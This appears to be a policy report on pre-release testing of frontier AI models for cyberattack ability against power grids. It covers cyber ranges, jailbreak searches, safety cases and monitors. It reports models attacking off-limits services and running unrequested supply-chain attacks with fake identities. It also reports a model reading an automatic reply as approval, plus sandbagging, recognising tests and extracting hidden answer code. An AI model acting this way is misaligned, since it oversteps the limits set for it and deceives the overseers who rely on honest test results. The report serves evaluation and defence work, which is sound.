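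Lawsuits are a poor way to discover a danger before anyone gets hurt, but they can compensate some victims. Test records would also help a court decide whether a developer had been careless.

### A better-defended grid

A well-defended grid is harder to attack, whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. Testing American models does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service with its own expert hackers, and the attackers in Poland got far by exploiting weak passwords and logins. If public money for security is limited, there is a good case for fixing such weaknesses first.

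The United States already has mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They sort a utility's computer systems by how much harm their loss could do, with stricter rules for the more important systems. In March 2026 the commission approved stronger rules for "low-impact" systems, the lowest category. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that utilities will have to protect remote users' passwords better and detect intrusions into these systems. The commission was worried about coordinated attacks on many low-impact systems, similar to what happened at Poland's wind and solar farms.

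But the standards apply to the bulk power system, which is mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines, and generally not to the local networks that deliver power to homes. In 2015, attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine by attacking companies that run such local networks.

Small utilities are a particular weakness. T&D World's *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization* describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group, stayed inside the network of a municipal utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days without causing an outage. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior Energy Department official who worries about rural utilities that supply military bases and have only one employee working on IT. Fitzsimmons also says the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

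Old equipment slows efforts to improve the grid's defenses. POWER's *Project Glasswing* notes that grid operators run decades-old control systems on which installing a security update takes days. Some devices are too old to update at all, and a utility may need years to replace them across its network. Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. POWER cites a figure from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, that the fastest AI-assisted intrusions now go from first access to stolen data in 25 minutes.

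Federal help is growing from a modest base. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps infrastructure owners defend themselves. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency for 2027, some $77 million more than the year before. More than $60 million would go towards hiring for critical positions. Each state or territory would also have a dedicated cybersecurity adviser, but one adviser can't do much for every small utility in a state like Texas.

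The Energy Department has a five-year programme, Project Armor, to strengthen important energy sites, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). It is also paying for AI tools that detect attacks. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports the department's claim that one of these tools, from Sandia National Laboratories, detected and located threats with 95 percent accuracy. These efforts deserve support, but they will take years to reach thousands of utilities, and developers will release many new models in that time.

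#### Warning and early access for defenders

Testing can help utilities use that time better. If a developer finds before release that its model is unusually good at discovering software flaws, it can let defenders use the model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. It did not release the model to the public, but started Project Glasswing to give access to large companies such as Microsoft and Cisco and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system widely used in firewalls. Dragos later joined the project to check its own products.

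Power companies had to wait longer for access. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that Duke Energy and other utilities spent months asking Anthropic and the government for access to the strongest models and received it only in late summer. Utilities therefore get early access only if someone decides to prioritize them. Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. By Anthropic's figures, the project's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. A utility that is slow to install updates may fall further behind as that number grows.

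Anthropic started Project Glasswing without being legally required to, which is a fair point in favor of voluntary action. The case for requiring tests concerns developers that wouldn't look for a dangerous ability, or would find one and release the model anyway. Required tests would reveal the danger to those developers, but defenders would benefit only if the law also required the developers to warn them.

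### Does a new model add to the danger?

Hackers already have search engines, equipment manuals, ready-made attack tools and older AI models. If a new model gives them nothing more, keeping it off the market protects nobody. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on the danger a model adds to what already exists, which they call "marginal risk". The objection has some force for power grids, since Dragos found that current models bring no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

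But testing is the way to find out whether a new model adds anything. Testers can compare how people perform a task with the new model, with an older one and with neither. If the new model makes no difference, the developer has a good reason to release it. So this objection is an argument against restricting a model without evidence, but a very weak one against testing it.

Looking only at the risk each new model adds can also be dangerous, because Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can build up over successive releases. If each of ten models made a successful attack 5 percent more likely than the one before it, the tenth would leave the risk about 63 percent higher than at the start, although no single increase looked alarming. A developer that compares its model with the most dangerous one already on the market will usually find that it adds little risk, and so will the next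 developer. A testing rule should therefore compare new models with a fixed starting point as well as with their competitors.

### Foreign and open models

The United States can make a foreign developer follow its rules if the developer sells access to American customers, but a foreign developer that posts its weights online can ignore those rules, and an attacker can download the model from anywhere. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were among the leading publishers of open-weight models. A bill in Congress would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which may protect government data but won't stop a hacker from using the models.

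This objection shows that testing cannot keep a dangerous ability from attackers indefinitely, but testing can still give defenders advance warning. If the strongest models belong to companies that must test them, and open models catch up within a year, then a test that reveals a dangerous ability gives utilities several months to prepare. They would have less time if open models caught up faster, and none if an untested foreign model gained the ability first. The value of testing also depends partly on how well CISA and the utilities can respond to a warning.

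### Cost and delay

Delaying a new model's release keeps doctors, engineers and researchers from using it. Delay can also weaken power companies' security, as Duke Energy's wait for access to Anthropic's models illustrates. Representative Gottheimer's federal bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. The review could therefore take two months, which is a long time when a developer's lead over open-weight competitors is less than a year.

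Bommasani and colleagues cite the seat belt requirement as a rule that saved lives without making cars less useful. Testing doesn't make a model less useful either, but the safeguards added after a bad result can. A filter that blocks requests to find flaws in a controller's program will hinder the utility's own engineers as well as an intruder. Vetting users can reduce this problem, and Anthropic now offers three levels of access to security teams that meet its requirements.

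The direct cost of testing should matter less to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, and thresholds such as those in SB 53 spare most small developers the law's heavier duties. Developers can run many tests while they prepare a product for launch, so a day of testing doesn't always delay the release by a day. A government review that starts only when the model is finished is more likely to delay the release. One way to limit the delay is to give every covered model a short screening test and reserve the long examination for those that show real skill at attacking industrial systems.

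## How is a model tested for the ability to attack infrastructure?

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it smaller tasks that resemble parts of such an attack and use the results to judge how dangerous the model would be. The developer does most of this work. Specialist companies also run tests, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models from several companies. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, illustrate most of the procedure.

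### Describing the attack

The developer first lists the specific attacks it fears, because "hacking" is too vague to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three scenarios. The most relevant to power grids is the disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure. The other two are self-spreading attack code aimed at a widely used system and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

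For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It considers both small groups and well-funded ones, and attacks the model might begin without a malicious user. This step produces a list of abilities to measure, such as finding flaws, writing reliable attack code and sustaining an intrusion.

### Setting the level that matters

The developer then decides how much ability would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the lower one, "High". A model reaches this level if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws. It also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites that aim at real-world effects.

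OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the upper level, "Critical", and either is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. (Hardened systems are ones whose owners have closed off unnecessary weak points and added extra defences.)
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

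The Critical definition doesn't mention industrial sites, so a model could qualify by breaking into browsers and operating systems. It also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Test scores inform the rating, but people at the company decide it.

### Choosing the tasks

#### Puzzles

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

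Puzzles are easy to score and repeat, but each tests a skill in isolation, and they are now almost too easy for the best models. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the model solved the six longest tasks every time. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours.

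#### Flaws in real software

Testers can also give the model real programs to attack. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

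OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In a harder test, the model must attack a current product without being told of a known flaw. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

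Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to carry out attacks, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top category.

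Of the software tests, SRE-Bench may be the most relevant to industrial equipment. It measures reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. An attacker who obtains a controller's firmware, the software built into the device, usually has no source code either. The benchmark's 262 program files include firmware. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7 percent. However, the programs were written for the test, so a high score doesn't show that a model understands any particular controller or the machine it runs.

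#### Simulated office networks

An attacker has to combine many such skills, and cyber ranges test whether a model can do so. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. It has standard hacking tools and decides for itself what to do next. The attack takes 32 steps, including finding machines, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

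In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough measure of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck.

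AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In results from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while Sol never solved it. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

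An error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside, though they still had no passwords. The goal was to take control of Windows computers, so Zero Energy tests the part of a grid attack that takes place in the office network but does not test attacks on the machinery.

#### Simulated industrial controllers

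AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, and so did GPT-5.5 in its first AISI test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the control system. Their failures therefore revealed little about whether they could have manipulated the controllers.

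AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which appears to be the latest public score. This is some of the best evidence that a model can carry an attack through to industrial equipment without human help. But it comes from three successful runs on one simulated system, and Cooling Tower doesn't test whether a model knows enough about a whole grid to cause a regional blackout.

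None of these testers reports using grid equipment such as protective relays or substation controllers. It is unclear whether any national laboratory or energy department has published a test of a frontier model against such equipment. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (Blakely and Vilim, 2026) describes a related project that uses a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory to imitate conditions in an advanced nuclear reactor. The researchers alter the loop's data to simulate attacks and study the difficulties of detecting them. The project appears to concern AI as a defence, not a frontier model's ability to attack a plant.

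#### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responds to an intrusion. Zero Energy also lacks real users, cloud services and the neglected old equipment that many organizations have.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations not to read the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation's lack of defenders matters less for a rural utility with one IT employee than for a large power company that monitors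 its network around the clock.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model can score badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. For the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI gave Astra source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents able to work in parallel. Testers also usually switch off the safeguards, because a refusal could look like a lack of skill and an attacker who bypassed the safeguards would have a more capable model than the one tested.

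Computing time greatly affects how well a model does. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI allows only 2.5 million for the puzzles it uses to track progress, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that the lower limit understates what the models can do.

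A successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a criminal group could afford many attempts. A developer that wants to know the worst a model could do should therefore spend as much on testing as a determined attacker would. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound, because more training, longer runs or different tools might reveal abilities its testers missed.

### Measuring the help to people

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone, but many attackers would work with it. Testers can measure how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who don't, with separate comparisons for beginners, experienced hackers and control engineers. The beginners' results would be especially useful for judging the risk to power grids, because few attackers have industrial expertise.

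This step has the least evidence behind it. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. OpenAI's experts kept their knowledge out of the browser and operating-system tests to see what Astra could do without their help.

A model's score when working alone is an imperfect measure of how much it would help a human attacker. If it can complete an attack alone, a beginner may need to do little more than choose a target. But a model that fails alone may still be dangerous when a skilled hacker uses it. For example, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers in Cooling Tower, but an experienced hacker might have got it past them in minutes.

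### Watching what the model does unsupervised

OpenAI tested whether a model would attack something without being asked by giving it very difficult hacking exercises and placing a vulnerable service nearby that it had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Sol tried to break into these off-limits services in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48 percent for Sol in what appears to be the same kind of test.

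AISI reached a less reassuring result when it tried a different scenario, a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked the models to carry out these attacks, which in Astra's case included creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

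Astra showed this behaviour much less often when its instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. In AISI figures that OpenAI published with the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. AISI reported a much higher rate of 29.2 percent later in September, so the two sets of runs may not be directly comparable. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but it sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

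Astra also frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

These tests carry risks of their own. In an earlier exercise, AISI gave models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which systems were out of bounds but not how they were allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI, one of the models, Sol, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy.

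### Testing the safeguards

Testers next turn the safeguards back on and try to get around them. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that makes the model answer many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

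AISI needed six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request the testers tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Outsiders have difficulty checking repairs made just before a release unless the developer allows time for another round of tests.

OpenAI first measured how often Astra itself refused hacking requests that used jailbreaks. It refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI then tested the model together with the filters around it. OpenAI used automated searches to find new jailbreaks that produced help with attack code, and added protections against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but they found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

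This step also shows how much the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for sample code showing that a flaw could be exploited. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92 percent. OpenAI has to be confident that anyone who receives Daybreak Blue is a defender.

### Deciding on release

The last step is to reach a decision based on the combined results, which took about a month for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, making Astra the first model to receive that rating.

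OpenAI based the rating on Astra's benchmark scores and especially on its attacks on the browser and the operating system. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that the model was not far beyond the threshold. Rating it Critical was still the cautious choice, because it obliged OpenAI to add protections that delayed the release and inconvenienced customers.

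OpenAI's framework allowed a model with this rating to be released, but its safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided they were good enough. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The general version refuses most advanced hacking work. OpenAI initially limited that work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to exceed its instructions. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work and that harmful actions could occur before it intervened.

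OpenAI knew about AISI's early supply-chain findings when it made this decision, since it published them in the system card on release day. It judged Astra more likely than Sol to respect security limits overall, and it relied on the monitor and filters as further protection. AISI had switched off the hacking filters for its tests, so its 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often the public version would attack.

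## Can test results show that a model cannot cause severe harm?

Test results can show that a model is unlikely to succeed at particular attacks under particular conditions, but they can't prove that it will never help anyone cause severe harm. Testers see only a sample of what the model can do, and attackers have much longer to work with it. How much this limit matters depends on what the developer claims.

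### Three claims a developer can make

A developer can claim that its model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reporting in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the model had reached none of the "critical capability levels" in the company's safety framework, which covers hacking among other dangers.

A developer can instead concede that its model is able to cause severe harm but claim that safeguards will keep people from using it that way. OpenAI took this position when it released GPT-6 Astra to the public.

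A developer can also claim that some risk remains but is acceptable for the form of release it has chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that, at the US government's request, the company first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and had told the government which partners were taking part. The same risk might be unacceptable if millions of anonymous customers had access.

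Capability tests mainly provide evidence about whether a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on its protections, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes. Attempts to defeat those protections then provide more useful evidence than capability tests. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on the model's benefits, which hacking tests don't measure.

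### The safety case

Developers can argue that a model cannot cause severe harm by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI lists three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. Unlike a table of test scores, a safety case lets a critic point to the exact step she doubts.

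*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presented the first detailed template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The template breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until test results can support them.

The broad claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk the model's benefits justify.

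The developer then separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Even an argument that the model cannot cause severe harm therefore depends on what the developer does later.

For familiar attacks, the developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's worked example, a technical person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable class of attacker. The developer should cover at least the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help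 with harder ones.

The template then uses proxy tasks that testers can run safely and that should predict performance in a real attack. These are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer sets a pass mark for each set, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles using only internet search.

The developer runs the tests and argues that its testers brought out the model's full ability. A low score supports the claim that the model cannot cause severe harm only if the test puzzles resemble the work of a real attack, the pass mark is set at the right level and the testers tried hard enough.

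Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail. A developer in a hurry might choose tasks its model performs badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know to test for them. Reliable data on how much models help people is also scarce, which makes the argument less credible.

#### A published case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind later published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini did not have both.

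Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months assessing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on Google's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything.

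Google's case did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They praised Google for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

Other researchers want to change how developers write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) recommends borrowing more from industries that have used safety cases for decades. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers under time pressure may have AI systems write their safety cases. A well-written safety case would then no longer show that the people approving the release understood it.

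### What a run of failures proves

If a model attacks a simulated substation ten times and fails every time, its true success rate could still be well above zero. A model with a success rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^10 chance of failing ten times in a row, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26 percent.

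For *n* failed runs the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It shrinks slowly, and an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate:

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 50 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The figures in the last column hold only if one failed attack doesn't make the next one harder. A utility attacked repeatedly might notice the early attempts and strengthen its defences, but an attacker could instead try 50 different utilities.

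The ten attempts that AISI gave several models on its cyber ranges are therefore too few to support a strong claim of inability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a long run on its hacking tasks, so 300 runs of one task would cost about $3,000. The total would be higher because a developer has to test many tasks.

Even 3,000 failures would bound the success rate only for that simulated substation, with the same tools, instructions and computing time. Another utility's network might contain a weakness that the model can exploit. The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent, so it doesn't apply if they all fail for the same irrelevant reason. In Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, Mythos Preview at first did not get past the office computers, and another thousand failures there would not have tested its skill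 with controllers.

### How a pass can mislead

#### Too little effort

A model may fail only because its testers stopped too soon. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's narrower hacking tasks remained unsolved until testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

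The budget also changes estimates of models' overall ability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* adds that a fixed budget can understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', so a test that was adequate last year may no longer be.

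A tester who keeps raising the budget until the score stops improving may run out of money before the model reaches its limit. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

A developer can also leave a safety margin by setting the pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend this partly because a government's hackers may have private collections of software flaws that they could use to train a model further. Nobody knows how wide the margin should be. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, an increase that could exceed a narrow margin.

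#### Later tools and cheaper computing

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its weights never change. Programmers build better tools around it, and cheaper computing lets attackers run it for longer. A test before release only measures what the model can do with the tools and computing prices of that time.

Google tests its models repeatedly and sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. It assumes that a model under the alert threshold will stay under the critical level until the next scheduled test. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a marked increase in its ability to help with hacking, so Google tested more often and sped up its work on protections. *Gemini 2.5* reports that no model reached the critical level in the extra tests.

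This works as long as progress between tests is fairly steady, and it isn't always. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly exceeded its earlier trend. The reviewers of Google's scheming case also noted that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the case relies on models lacking. They want each safety case to list the observations that would make it invalid.

#### Models that recognize a test

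A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently during the test. It might deliberately do badly on a hacking test, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow the rules only because it suspects someone is watching.

Frontier models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell which was which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

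Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results don't show how often a model considers this unprompted or behaves differently when it suspects a test. But they cite evidence that some models bring it up themselves. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the rate of such remarks is only a minimum for how often models recognize tests.

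Testers can make their simulations more realistic. They can also suppress the internal signals that appear when a model classifies a situation as a likely test, then see whether its behaviour changes, as researchers have done with several models. Suppressing these signals requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers don't have if they can only send it requests.

Sandbagging is hard to detect even when testers know to look for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their ability during tests. The other team had 160 working hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying the instructions and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged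 all three of the remaining models.

The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But this training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

In a safety test, recovering a hidden ability matters more than identifying which model is hiding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training routinely. They warn that models trained to underperform on purpose may be easier to fix than a model that learned to do so on its own. They also used questions with clear correct answers, and a tester who wants to know whether a model can bring down a regional grid has no such answer to train it on.

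#### Cheating

Models can also cheat on tests, which makes their scores hard to interpret. METR (2026), a research organization that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

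METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend.

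Cheating would be even harder to score in a hacking test than it was in these tests. A model that breaks into the scoring system fails the exercise, but it also shows that it can break into a computer system. A developer that records the attempt only as a failure may be discarding evidence of the ability it is testing for.

Outside testers can help because they have less reason to overlook such problems. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

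METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would have to ask whether it had merely learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't answer this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

#### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights undermines any claim that depends on safeguards, because people who download the model may be able to remove those safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument for restricting a dangerous model. The argument assumes that nobody will steal the model's weights or modify it to unlock its harmful abilities. A developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on either assumption.

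Testers should therefore examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and after the kind of extra training an attacker could afford. In the sandbagging contest, a single example was enough to bring back abilities that training had hidden, and someone who downloads a model could try the same thing.

Monitoring and repeat tests are much less useful for a model that the developer can't recall. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in a safety case for an open release. The developer would need a wider safety margin at the outset to cover improvements that other people will make over several years.

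### Why the argument moves to safeguards

A single success refutes the claim that a model can't perform a task. Mythos Preview has completed the Cooling Tower simulation, and GPT-6 Astra has broken through AISI's hardest simulated network. Their developers can no longer claim that these models can't carry out such attacks, even if they doubt that the simulations resemble a real utility.

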